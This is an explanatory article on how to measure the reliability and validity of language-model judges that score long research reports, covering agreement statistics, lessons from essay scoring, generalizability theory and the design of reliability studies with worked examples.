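# Measuring the reliability of model judges that grade long reports on several dimensions

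## What model judges of long reports do, and what reliability means

A model judge is a language model that scores a text against written criteria. Researchers use these judges to grade long documents, especially reports by "deep research" agents, systems that take a question, search the web over many steps and return a report with citations. People need a long time to read such a report, while a judge can grade one for a few cents. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark for these agents, compares similar benchmarks, all of which rely on a model judge. How far to trust the judges' scores is a measurement problem that examination boards faced with human graders long before language models existed.

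In *DeepResearch Bench*, by Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), experts and a model judge graded the same reports. The benchmark has 100 research tasks, collected from specialists in 22 fields. To compare the judge with people, Du and colleagues used the 50 Chinese tasks and four agents, which makes 200 reports. Three experts scored each report on four dimensions: comprehensiveness (whether it covers the important parts of the subject), insight (the depth of its analysis), instruction following and readability. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), reuses these scores and gives the scale as 0 to 100. It puts the median report length at about 9,600 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and the longest at about 158,000. The experts spent 225 hours in total, so each expert spent about 22 minutes on each report. Du and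 colleagues estimate that a thorough reading takes 30 to 60 minutes, which means the human scores rest on fairly quick readings.

The judge, at that time Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same work by a more roundabout route. For each task it sets weights for the four dimensions, averaging over several attempts, and then writes a list of weighted criteria under each dimension. Next it receives the report side by side with a reference report on the same task and scores both from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The weights turn these marks into one total per report, and the final score is the report's share of the two totals:

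final score = report total / (report total + reference total)

If a report totals 7 points and its reference totals 8, the report scores 7/(7 + 8), or about 47 on a scale of 100. A report as good as its reference scores 50. A 47 from the judge therefore means something quite different from an expert's 47, and Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional gaps instead of absolute values. They added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time gave high marks to nearly everything.

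Across the 300 possible pairs of reports on the same task, the judge preferred the same report as the experts 71.33% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 68.44% of the time. These figures may not be enough to support Du and colleagues' conclusion that their method evaluates reports reliably and accurately. The judge was compared with the average of three experts, which is steadier than any single expert's judgment. Agreement about which of two reports is better also doesn't show whether a score of 47 would stay the same with another judge model or another judge instruction (the prompt that tells the judge what to do).

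### Scoring one report, comparing two, ranking several

Chen and colleagues distinguish three formats. In pointwise judging, the judge receives one text and returns a score or a label. In pairwise judging, it receives two and returns a preference. In listwise judging, it receives several and returns a ranking, as when experts in one of their datasets ranked four surveys of the same computer science topic. DeepResearch Bench falls between the first two, since the judge gives every report its own score but always receives a second report with it.

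*RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade students' mathematics, matches pointwise scoring to uses that need a calibrated absolute judgment, such as grading against a rubric, and pairwise comparison to collecting preferences. A preference only ranks two reports, and the better one may still omit half of what the task required. A single score can fail to rank them, because both can get 8 out of 10 even when one is plainly more useful.

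In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people compare 80 pairs of research reports without knowing which system wrote which, then used a judge to predict their preferences. Pointwise scores alone predicted 77.5% of the preferences, pairwise comparisons alone 82.5%, and the two combined 86.25%. The first two figures differ by only four pairs, and the two formats covered partly different qualities, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of format. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues produced an improved, a worsened and an equivalent version of each of 40 reports, and human reviewers confirmed the direction of the change. The combined method recognized 32 of the 40 improvements, but when the comparison criteria were turned into separate 1–5 scores for each report, the judge recognized only 6. The gap was much smaller for worsened versions, where the combined method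 recognized 19 of 40 and separate scores 14. Separate scores did slightly better at recognizing equivalent versions, with 29 of 39 against 26 for the combined method. Wu and colleagues tuned the threshold for calling a tie on these same revisions, which inflates all the numbers, but it is hard to explain a difference of 32 to 6 that way. Separate scores on a coarse scale apparently miss small improvements that a direct comparison detects.

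Comparing reports in pairs requires many more judgments than scoring each report once. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs per task, so the nine systems of Wu and colleagues produce 36 pairs per task and 1,440 over 40 tasks, against 360 single reports, and they had the judge read every pair in both orders. A forced choice can also produce a winner when the judge's scores show no clear difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a test of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on pairs of answers to questions, which are not research reports. On a 10-point scale, their scores for the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, with no statistically significant difference between the answers. The same models still picked a winner when asked to, and on many questions the winner changed when the researchers repeated the request. A pairwise verdict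 doesn't show how close the decision was unless the judge may declare a tie, and judges seem to have trouble with ties. The combined method of Wu and colleagues recovered none of the seven ties that their human readers had declared.

### Whole dimensions and small checks

A judge can score a dimension such as comprehensiveness directly, or it can answer a list of small yes-or-no questions and use the number of yes answers as the score. *DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) uses only the second method. It has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria, about 71 per task, drawn from articles by experts and grouped under information recall, analysis and presentation. People with relevant expertise spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria. Even the strongest systems satisfied fewer than half of the criteria.

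Small checks leave less room for interpretation. In *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks from business settings, four people decided whether each of 264 findings appeared in a list of correct findings, and they agreed with the judge in over 91% of cases. But a report gets no credit for an excellent argument that the list's makers didn't anticipate, and some qualities can't be broken into small checks at all. Readability seems to be one of them. The criteria of Wu and colleagues use graded scales instead of yes or no, but reviewers had to decide whether each criterion made sense for a single report. All 669 criteria about meeting the task's requirements did, while 120 of the 121 criteria about readability ended up as comparisons between two reports.

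### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which scores would stay the same if another acceptable judge, instruction, run or task replaced the one used. Validity is the extent to which the evidence supports how people interpret and use the scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the social sciences and links reliability to random error, which makes repeated measurements scatter, and validity to systematic error, which shifts them all in the same direction.

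Suppose experts agree that a report deserves a score of 70. One judge scores every report 20 points too low, so it gives this one 50 on every run, which is consistent but wrong. A second judge gives it 60, 80, 65 and 75 on four runs. These scores average 70, but a single run could be off by as much as 10 points in either direction. Averaging more runs reduces the second judge's error but not the first's, because the first judge's error is the same every time.

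How much the 20 points matter depends on how the scores are used. They do not change a ranking of ten reports. But if a report must score at least 60 to be published, the first judge rejects every report that experts would score between 60 and 79. Measurement specialists therefore distinguish two kinds of reliability. Relative reliability concerns the ranking of texts. Absolute reliability concerns how scores compare with a fixed standard, so it also counts differences in severity (one judge's tendency to score lower than another) as error.

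Chen and colleagues describe an error that is harder to find than a constant error of 20 points. A user wanted to know how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report was about 12,000 tokens long and covered the general subject at length, but it spent only a few sentences on orientation, which was the actual question. The judge gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87. Rerunning the judge would probably not have exposed the problem, because a judge that rewards broad coverage even when the question is barely answered can do so on every run.

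Most work on model judges supports their validity only by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. Chehbouni and colleagues call this convergent validity and distinguish it from other kinds, such as content validity, which is whether the scoring captures all the relevant parts of the quality being measured. Convergent evidence is also only as good as the human scores behind it. Chehbouni and colleagues traced how three later papers used SummEval, a well-known set of human-scored news summaries, to test judges on "fluency". The original raters had looked at several summaries together and scored them from 1 to 5. The later papers scored summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1–3 or 1–100, and only one of the three kept the original definition of fluency. These differences make it unclear which quality the judges and the human raters agree on when their scores correlate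 highly.

### What the agreement statistics register

Three statistics are common in this literature, and they can give very different results for the same judge. In an invented example, experts score five reports 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and three model judges score the same reports. The first judge always scores 20 points too low. The second is right on average but makes errors of 10 points. The third puts the reports in the right order but squeezes their scores into a range of 8 points.

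| | Expert | Severe judge | Noisy judge | Compressed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 66 |
| Report 2 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 68 |
| Report 3 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Report 4 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 72 |
| Report 5 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 74 |
| Correlation with expert | | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Weighted kappa | | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Intraclass correlation | | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow a straight line when plotted against the expert's. Any rising line counts as a perfect fit, so the severe judge and the compressed judge both get 1.00. Noise lowers the correlation but severity and compression don't, so the noisy judge has the lowest correlation of the three, although its scores are the closest to the expert's.

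Weighted kappa compares the actual gaps between two raters' scores with the gaps expected by chance. In the usual quadratic form, a gap of 20 points counts four times as much as a gap of 10. The severe judge's score differs from the expert's by 20 points on every report, so the average squared gap is 400. Pairing every expert score with every judge score gives the average squared gap expected by chance, which is 800. Kappa is therefore 1 − 400/800 = 0.50. Kappa reflects severity, compression and noise, but a value of 0.50 alone does not show which of them is present.

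The intraclass correlation, or ICC, compares how much the reports differ from one another with how much the raters differ about the same report. Du and colleagues use its simplest form:

ICC(1,1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

MSB is the mean square between reports, MSW is the mean square among raters of the same report, and k is the number of raters. For the severe judge and the expert, MSB is 500 and MSW is 200, so the ICC is 300/700, or 0.43. Other forms of the ICC first remove the average difference between raters, and one of those would give the severe judge 1.00. If a paper reports an ICC without naming the form, readers can't tell whether severity counted as error.

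The severe judge and the compressed judge get similar values for kappa and the ICC, but the severe judge's scores need 20 points added, while the compressed judge's scores need to be stretched over a wider range. The average difference between raters and the spread of each rater's scores distinguish the two problems, and both are easy to publish next to the coefficient.

All three statistics also depend on how much the reports differ in quality. Suppose the noisy judge grades five reports with expert scores of 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74, and makes the same errors as before (+10, −10, 0, +10, −10). The correlation drops from 0.80 to zero, kappa also drops to zero, and the ICC drops to 0.11, even though the judge is no less accurate. A similar effect probably explains the gap between two figures from DeepResearch Bench. When Du and colleagues averaged each agent's scores over all tasks, judge and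 experts correlated at 0.995, but within single tasks the correlation averaged 0.60. Averaging over 50 tasks cancels most errors, and the 0.995 rests on only four points, one per agent. The 0.60 already leaves out 13 of the 50 tasks, on which the ICC among the experts was negative because they differed more about the same report than the four reports differed from each other.

Raw percentages of agreement can also mislead when the judgments are categories such as "A is better", since two people flipping coins would agree half the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 pairs of research reports, each labeled by three experts. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. Chance alone would give about 50%, so the experts gained 21.4 of the 50 possible points above chance, which gives a kappa of 0.43. The 91.3% agreement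 on small checks in *DRBench* comes with a kappa of 0.683. If both figures describe the same judgments, chance agreement there was about 73%, probably because one of the two answers was much more common than the other. Agreement on the small checks is still higher after correcting for chance, but by less than the percentages suggest.

### Essay scoring as the precedent

People have long graded lengthy free-form texts on several dimensions, and the best-documented case is the student essay. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) sketch the history in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*. Large testing programs such as the Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test, traditionally gave each essay to two human raters so that one rater's error would not decide a student's score. Testing programs train their raters and watch for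 severity, halo (a rater's general impression affects the score on every dimension), and drift (a rater's standards change over weeks of work). Agreement between raters and one rater's consistency over time became separate measurements.

In 1966 Ellis Page introduced Project Essay Grade, an automated scorer that used regression to predict human scores from features such as essay length and word frequency. Commercial systems followed, including the Educational Testing Service's e-rater, and testing programs often used them as the second rater alongside a person. Page's program could be consistent and still be wrong. It gave the same essay the same score every time, but it based that score partly on length, which can predict human scores without being a measure of good writing.

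Song and colleagues extend this tradition to language models. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote four short texts, with 15 minutes per text. Two trained raters and seven models scored all 120 texts on an overall scale and three dimensions. Human scores were more reliable overall than the models' scores. The method, generalizability theory, is not specific to essays. It splits the variation in scores into variance components, which are the parts due to writers, raters, tasks and their combinations.

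These essays still differ greatly from research reports. A text written in 15 minutes is about a page long, and a rater can hold all of it in mind. Reports run to thousands of words and make factual claims that a reader cannot check from the text alone. The main scoring method of DeepResearch Bench does not check these claims, and it removes the citations before the judge sees the report. A separate procedure pairs each statement with the web page it cites and has a model decide whether the page supports it. Wu and colleagues used a judge that could look up sources, and found that its agreement with people was lowest on evidence, at 58.75%, compared with 78.75% on reasoning. The human scores used for comparison are also weaker. Essay raters train on a common rubric, but Du and colleagues gave their experts only basic scoring criteria, to avoid biasing them, and limited each expert to three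 tasks.

Unlike a human rater, a model judge can grade the same report ten times with no memory of having read it before. In DeepResearch Bench, a rerun of the judge cost about 13 cents per task. Reruns make random error cheap to measure, but ten runs of one model can't replace ten raters, because they share any systematic errors the model has. All the grading can also switch to a different model in a day. On 11 May 2026, the DeepResearch Bench maintainers announced that GPT-5.5 would replace Gemini 2.5 Pro as the official judge because Google was about to retire the older model (Ayanami0730, *DeepResearch Bench*). On the 200 reports with expert scores, the new judge matched 73% of the experts' preferences, slightly more than the old one, but its correlation with the experts on the four agents' average scores was 0.897, down from 0.995. The maintainers kept a separate leaderboard for each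 judge during the changeover.

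## Choosing what the study varies

A study of a judge's reliability starts with the decision the scores will inform, because a disagreement that is harmless for one decision can be serious for another. For example, a judge that scores every report 20 points too low doesn't change their ranking, but it can push good reports below a pass mark. A company choosing between two systems needs more than a fair ranking of one report from each, because which system writes the better report may vary by task.

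In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. In essay research this is usually the writer. For someone ranking reports it is the report, and for the company it is the system, whose score is an average over its reports.

When the aim is to rank reports, error is anything that could change their order, such as one judge's taste for long background sections. When reports must reach a pass mark, a judge's overall severity is also error. When the aim is to compare systems, the choice of tasks becomes another source of error. If a system writes one excellent report and many ordinary ones, the excellent one really is better for a reader choosing among reports on that task, but its effect on the system's score partly reflects which tasks the researchers happened to pick. A judge's preference for one system's style also distorts a comparison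 of systems more than a ranking of reports, because it recurs on every task and doesn't average out.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, treated the system as the object of measurement. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models, each configured in three ways) on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from chat benchmarks, so the answers were much shorter than research reports. On two of the benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between systems accounted for only 4.1–4.5% of the variance in scores, so a judge could score single answers quite consistently and still struggle to tell these systems apart.

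The judge can also be the object of measurement. In *Generalizability of High Frequency Oscillation Evaluations in the Ripple Band*, reviewers looked for a certain pattern in short stretches of recordings. The paper analyzes the same data twice, once to identify the stretches with the pattern and once to measure how strict each reviewer was. Applying the second analysis to judge scores can show which judge model is most severe.

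### Crossed and nested designs

Two facets are crossed when every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other, for example when every judge scores the reports on every task. Judges are nested in tasks when each task has its own judges. In *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2003) writes p × t × r when persons, tasks and raters are crossed, and p × (r:t) when each task has its own raters.

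Nesting, where each group of tasks has its own judges, saves work but makes some effects impossible to separate. If one judge scores only the medical tasks and another only the legal ones, a low average for the legal reports may come from weak reports or from a severe judge. In *Measuring medical students’ professional competencies in a problem-based curriculum*, each occasion had its own tutors as raters, so the researchers could not estimate how much particular tutors favored particular students. The human scores in DeepResearch Bench have a similar weakness because no expert scored reports for more than three tasks.

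Examination boards accept nesting because no examiner can read everything, but model judges can, so a study of them can usually cross all the facets that the researchers control. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges each scored all 977 Brazilian student essays three times, giving 35,172 scorings with none missing. The essays were still nested in eight writing tasks, because each essay answers one task, and the repeated runs were nested in each pairing of judge and essay. The same nesting applies to research reports.

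### Random and fixed facets

A facet is random if the conditions in the study stand for others that would have worked equally well, and fixed if the conclusions cover only the conditions used. Song and colleagues treated the type of writing task as fixed, because every version of their test would contain the same two types, but they treated the tasks within each type as random.

Treating a facet as fixed instead of random can change a reliability coefficient a great deal. In an invented example by Brennan, people write on three tasks and two raters score each text. With both tasks and raters random, the coefficient is 0.74 for ranking the writers and 0.68 for reading their scores against a fixed standard. Treating the tasks as fixed raises the coefficients to 0.88 and 0.86 for the same scores, but they then apply only to how well people write on these three tasks, not to how well they write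 in general.

In *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2000) considers random facets almost always preferable to fixed ones and warns about facets that researchers fix without noticing. If every student answers the same single task, the task is "hidden and fixed", and a student's luck with that task counts as ability.

Researchers differ on whether to treat judge models as fixed or random. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats instructions and test items as random but judge models as fixed, because people usually pick a judge deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of models. Anand treats judges as a sample from a population and shows how much reliability depends on which models that population includes. On MT-Bench, the highest reliability a single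 judge could reach, however many questions were used, was 0.600 when the panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and 0.798 with six current judges. A leaderboard that reports only the scores of one named judge can treat that judge as fixed. But a claim that one system writes better reports than another should hold for other competent judges too, so researchers who make that claim have to treat judges as random and say which models they would accept as judges.

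### An example design

The following study is feasible for a small team. Every system answers every task, and every judge scores every report twice under each instruction.

| What varies | Number | Role in the study | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 | Random | 40 tasks |
| Systems | 4 | Object of measurement when comparing systems | 160 reports |
| Judges | 4 | Random, or fixed if the claim names the judges | 640 calls |
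| Judge instructions | 3 | Random | 1,920 calls |
| Runs | 2 | Random, nested in each combination of the others | 3,840 calls |

The count of 3,840 calls assumes that one call scores all dimensions. Scoring four dimensions in separate calls would raise it to 15,360. At 13 cents per call, the cost of a rerun in DeepResearch Bench, the 3,840 calls would cost about $500.

The design is better suited to ranking reports than to comparing systems, because it has 160 reports but only four systems. Even with 42 systems, Anand estimated the variance between systems with an uncertainty of more than 100%. The smallest detectable difference between two systems doesn't depend on that variance, and Anand estimated it to within about 7%. With four systems and four judges, an estimate of this difference will still be rough, but it is more informative than a reliability coefficient.

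Each system also writes just one report per task, so researchers can't tell whether it is good at that task or got lucky. For one question set, Anand had twelve systems answer twice more under identical settings, which produced pairs with a true difference of zero. A second set of reports from one of the four systems would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

If 3,840 calls are too many, repeated runs should be the first thing cut. In Sunkavalli's essay study, they accounted for 7.8% of the variance. Messing compared designs for a benchmark in which judges decide whether an answer is safe. Using three judges and three instructions without repeats, instead of one judge and one instruction, cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. Using five instructions and eight repeats with the same three judges gained only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the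 one-judge design.

Differences between runs can matter more than this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small models scored the same answers 50 times, and 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the reruns. But noise between runs is the easiest kind to average out. In the example design, each system's average is taken over 960 scores, or 480 if every combination has only one run.

Researchers still need a second run on some tasks to separate noise between runs from a judge's stable opinion of a particular report. A second run on 10 of the 40 tasks gives 480 repeated pairs, which is enough to estimate the noise, and reduces the total to 2,400 calls. Each repeat also has to be a new response. The service Anand used to call the judges stored earlier responses, and at first it returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeated runs, which would have made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

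Instructions can be cut back next, but it is better to score fewer reports under each wording than to test fewer wordings. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) simulated 200 studies, each with 210 texts and three wordings. In one scenario the true variance due to wording was 0.175 and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, so a single study's estimate could easily be near zero or twice the true value. Scoring half of the reports under six wordings takes as many calls as scoring all of them under three.

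A study that compares systems should cut everything else before it cuts the number of tasks or judges. Brennan describes a California science assessment in which students worked on five practical tasks and three raters scored the results. The raters hardly differed, but students who did well on one task often did badly on another. Five tasks with three raters gave a reliability of 0.73 for ranking students. Ten tasks with one rater would give 0.82 and require ten scorings per student instead of fifteen. However, those raters had training and precise rubrics. On Sunkavalli's English essays, severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among model judges as between trained raters, so a study of model judges can't reduce the number of judges in the same way.

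These proportions differ across applications, and Messing recommends a small crossed pilot before the main study. In one test, a pilot led to the same broad advice as a full study eight times its size.

### Interchangeable instructions

The three instructions in the design should make the same request in different words. Messing requires them to share the task or rubric, the text to be scored, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring mode. "Rate the report's coverage from 1 to 10" and "On a scale of 1 to 10, how good is the report's coverage?" meet these conditions. Adding a reference report to one instruction, as in DeepResearch Bench, would violate them because the score would then depend on a second text.

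Ignoring the conditions can badly distort the estimate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Messing tried five wordings, one of which left out the request to answer with a letter. Many responses to that wording broke off before giving an answer. Among the other four, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including the fifth and marking its incomplete responses as wrong would have raised this to 70%.

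Removing the rubric also changes more than the prompt's wording. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well judges grade AI agents' use of software tools. Replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered one judge's agreement with the correct answers by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, while changing the randomness of its output moved agreement by at most 0.6 points. The size of the rubric effect changed with another judge and another agent model, and on hard queries its direction changed too. Researchers who want to compare prompts with and without a rubric should treat the prompt format as a separate, fixed facet.

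It is best to decide which instructions are interchangeable before looking at any scores, because dropping a wording whose results look odd would remove the variation that the study is meant to measure. Sunkavalli tried a paraphrased rubric in each language. The order of the judges from lenient to severe hardly changed in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56). Leaving out the English paraphrase would have hidden this useful evidence about the judges.

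### Why one judge under one instruction is not enough

If a study uses one judge and one instruction, both are hidden and fixed, like the single task in Brennan's warning. Suppose the judge overrates every report that has many headings. Those reports look better, and the error can't be detected from the scores. Reruns repeat such errors and can still agree perfectly. In a pilot with 20 short answers, Zhu got identical scores from two runs and therefore a coefficient of 1.000.

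Zhu uses KR-20 to show how misleading a coefficient from one judge can be. Kuder and Richardson published KR-20 in 1937 for tests made of yes-or-no items. It is close to 1 if texts that satisfy one item on a checklist tend to satisfy the others, and close to 0 if the items are unrelated.

Zhu assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them. It got 4.72% of these verdicts wrong, almost always by accepting an item that the answer didn't contain. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts, so a value of 0.52 here isn't evidence of a mediocre judge.

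The close match is partly a coincidence. Errors scattered at random at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised it again. The choice of texts affects KR-20 more generally. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 averaged 0.01 when all the texts were equally complete apart from chance and 0.68 when they ranged from nearly empty to nearly complete. KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate on one set of texts and 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set.

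Zhu therefore recommends computing every coefficient on the correct verdicts as well. If an error-free judge would also get 0.52 on these texts, the low value is no evidence against the judge. The same check shows that two statistics often used with pass marks are also well below 1 for an error-free judge.

Zhu's texts were only a few sentences long, and judging them was more like spotting a sentence than assessing an argument, so the error rate probably doesn't apply to research reports. The reasoning about hidden facets still applies because it doesn't depend on length. The check is harder to apply to reports. Experts can establish the correct answers for a sample of yes-or-no criteria, such as those in DeepResearch Bench II, but nobody has an error-free score for insight. For dimensions like insight, researchers have to vary the judge and the instruction.

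Even then, errors that all the judges share look like real differences in quality. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of elementary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, giving each model several kinds of instructions. They compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's students learned. The choice of model and instructions accounted for only 15% of the error, and the models shared much of the rest. A crossed study without the learning data would have counted those shared errors as real differences between lessons.

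## Computing the sources of error and predicting the effect of more judges

Researchers analyze the scores from a reliability study in two steps. In a generalizability (G) study, they estimate how much of the variance comes from each source, such as judges or runs. In a decision (D) study, they use those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be under another design, for example with three judges instead of one. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the method in a 1972 book, and the formulas here follow Brennan's account of it. If judges score several dimensions, researchers can repeat the analysis for each one.

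### The parts of a score

Suppose two judges each score the same three reports twice. All three reports answer the same task, and the scores are invented.

| | Judge 1, run 1 | Judge 1, run 2 | Judge 2, run 1 | Judge 2, run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 58 | 62 | 52 | 48 | 55 |
| Report B | 72 | 68 | 48 | 52 | 60 |
| Report C | 78 | 82 | 82 | 78 | 80 |

The average of all twelve scores is 65. Judge 2 gave report B a 48 on its first run, which is 17 points below that average. Report B averages 60 across both judges, which accounts for 5 of the 17 points. Judge 2 is severe and averages 60 across the three reports, which accounts for another 5. These two effects predict a score of 55, but Judge 2 averages 50 on report B, so 5 more points come from this judge scoring this particular report lower than expected. The last 2 points are noise between runs.

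As a formula, with × for an effect that belongs to one particular combination:

score = overall average + report + judge + judge × report + run

A study with several tasks needs two more terms. Some tasks lead to higher scores than others, and a judge can be severe on medical tasks but lenient on legal ones:

score = overall average + task + report + judge + judge × task + judge × report + run

Every term after the overall average has its own variance component. The component for reports is the variance that would remain if every acceptable judge scored every report so many times that all the errors averaged out.

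### Estimating the components

The three reports average 55, 60 and 80. The variance of these averages overstates how much the reports really differ, because the judges' opinions of particular reports and the noise between runs also push the averages apart. Analysis of variance corrects for this with mean squares. The mean square for reports is the sum of the averages' squared distances from the overall average of 65 (100 + 25 + 225 = 350), multiplied by the four scores behind each average and divided by the number of reports minus one, which gives 4 × 350/2 = 700. Similar calculations give the other mean squares in the table, where V stands for a variance component.

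| Source | Mean square | What it estimates | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 8 | V(run) | 8 |
| Judge × report | 100 | V(run) + 2 × V(judge × report) | (100 − 8)/2 = 46 |
| Judge | 300 | V(run) + 2 × V(judge × report) + 6 × V(judge) | (300 − 100)/6 = 33 |
| Report | 700 | V(run) + 2 × V(judge × report) + 4 × V(report) | (700 − 100)/4 = 150 |

The multipliers are counts of scores. Each judge gives 2 scores to each report and 6 in total, and each report receives 4. Subtracting the mean square for judge × report from the mean square for reports leaves only the part due to real differences between reports.

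The subtraction can produce a negative estimate, even though a variance can't be negative. If Judge 2 had given every report 10 more points, the two judges would have had the same average, the mean square for judges would have been 0, and the estimated component would have been (0 − 100)/6, or about −17. The estimate would be negative because even equally severe judges normally have slightly different averages in a sample of three reports, so identical averages are closer than expected by chance. Researchers usually replace such estimates with zero, as Song and colleagues did in their study of Chinese writing. Their severity component for seven models on one type of task is 0.000, more likely because the samples were small than because all seven models were equally strict.

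The other common method is a mixed model, which treats each source as a random effect and finds the variances that fit the scores best. Messing fits one by restricted maximum likelihood with the R package lme4. A mixed model can handle missing scores, while the simple formulas above need the same number of scores in every combination. If no scores are missing and no estimate is negative, the two methods give the same estimates. Sunkavalli had planned to use restricted maximum likelihood for the Brazilian essays but switched to mean squares because the data were complete.

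### Twelve judges and 977 student essays

Sunkavalli's August 2026 study is large enough to show what a D study can predict. The judges scored the essays from 0 to 1,000.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay within task | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge × task | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Run | 1,877 | 7.8% |

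These components describe one judge scoring one essay once. To predict the error in an average, divide each component by the number of judges or runs that the average covers. With J judges and R runs per judge, the errors for essays on the same task are:

relative error = V(judge × essay)/J + V(run)/(J × R)

absolute error = relative error + V(judge)/J + V(judge × task)/J

Relative error leaves out a judge's severity, including any extra severity on this task, because it doesn't change the order of the essays. The task component appears in neither formula, since essays on the same task share it. Either kind of reliability is then the essay component divided by the sum of the essay component and the error:

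reliability = V(essay)/(V(essay) + error)

With relative error this is called the generalizability coefficient, and with absolute error the dependability coefficient.

For one judge and one run, the relative error is 3,471 + 1,877 = 5,348, so the relative reliability is 13,716/(13,716 + 5,348) = 0.72. The absolute error also includes 4,048 and 245, for a total of 9,641, so the absolute reliability is lower, at 0.59. Running the same judge ten times divides only the run component (1,877) by ten. The relative error falls to 3,659 and the absolute error to 7,952, which raises the relative reliability to 0.79 and the absolute reliability to 0.63. Using ten judges once each divides every error component by ten, which raises them to 0.96 and 0.93.

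| Design | Calls per essay | Relative reliability | Absolute reliability | Standard error against a fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 run | 1 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 98 points |
| 1 judge, 10 runs | 10 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 89 points |
| 2 judges, 1 run each | 2 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 69 points |
| 3 judges, 1 run each | 3 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 57 points |
| 5 judges, 2 runs each | 10 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 42 points |
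| 10 judges, 1 run each | 10 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 31 points |

Ten calls therefore improve the scores far more when they are split among ten judges than when they all go to one. Even with unlimited runs, a single judge would reach only 0.80 and 0.64, less than two judges reach with one run each. The high values for ten judges mean that another ten judges of the same kind would give similar scores, but they don't show that experts would agree.

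An older shortcut misses this difference. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of k times as many scorings from the current reliability r alone:

predicted reliability = k × r/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.72 and k = 10, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.96, which is right for ten judges but badly wrong for ten runs of one judge. Brennan warns that the formula generally fails when a design has two or more random facets. In the California science assessment, it predicts that a second rater would raise reliability from 0.70 to 0.82. The actual increase is only to 0.72, because a second rater doesn't reduce the error that arises when students do well on one task and badly on another.

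The components also show how many judges a target reliability requires. With one run per judge, a relative reliability of 0.90 requires four judges and an absolute reliability of 0.90 requires seven. Raising the target to 0.95 doubles these to eight and fourteen.

### How far to trust the predictions

The predictions of a D study are only as certain as the estimates from the G study, and the severity component is the least certain of these when there are few judges. Sunkavalli's severity estimate of 4,048 comes from only 12 judges, and the number of essays they scored doesn't change that. If severity is roughly normally distributed across judge models, the usual 95% interval runs from half this estimate to almost three times it. Across that interval, the absolute reliability of one judge and one run ranges from about 0.44 to 0.64. With four judges, as in the example design for research reports,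 the interval would run from a third of the estimate to about 14 times it.

This calculation also assumes that the judges are drawn independently from the population of acceptable judges, which is rarely true. Six of Sunkavalli's 12 judges are Claude models from Anthropic. Anand tested five open-weight judges and found that judges from different model families disagreed about 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge used the scale. A panel of related models can therefore make a judge from another company look more interchangeable than it is.

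The predictions also describe an average judge. In Sunkavalli's data, the noise between runs was about six times as large for some judges as for others, so a team that has already chosen its judges should check each judge's noise before deciding how many runs to do.

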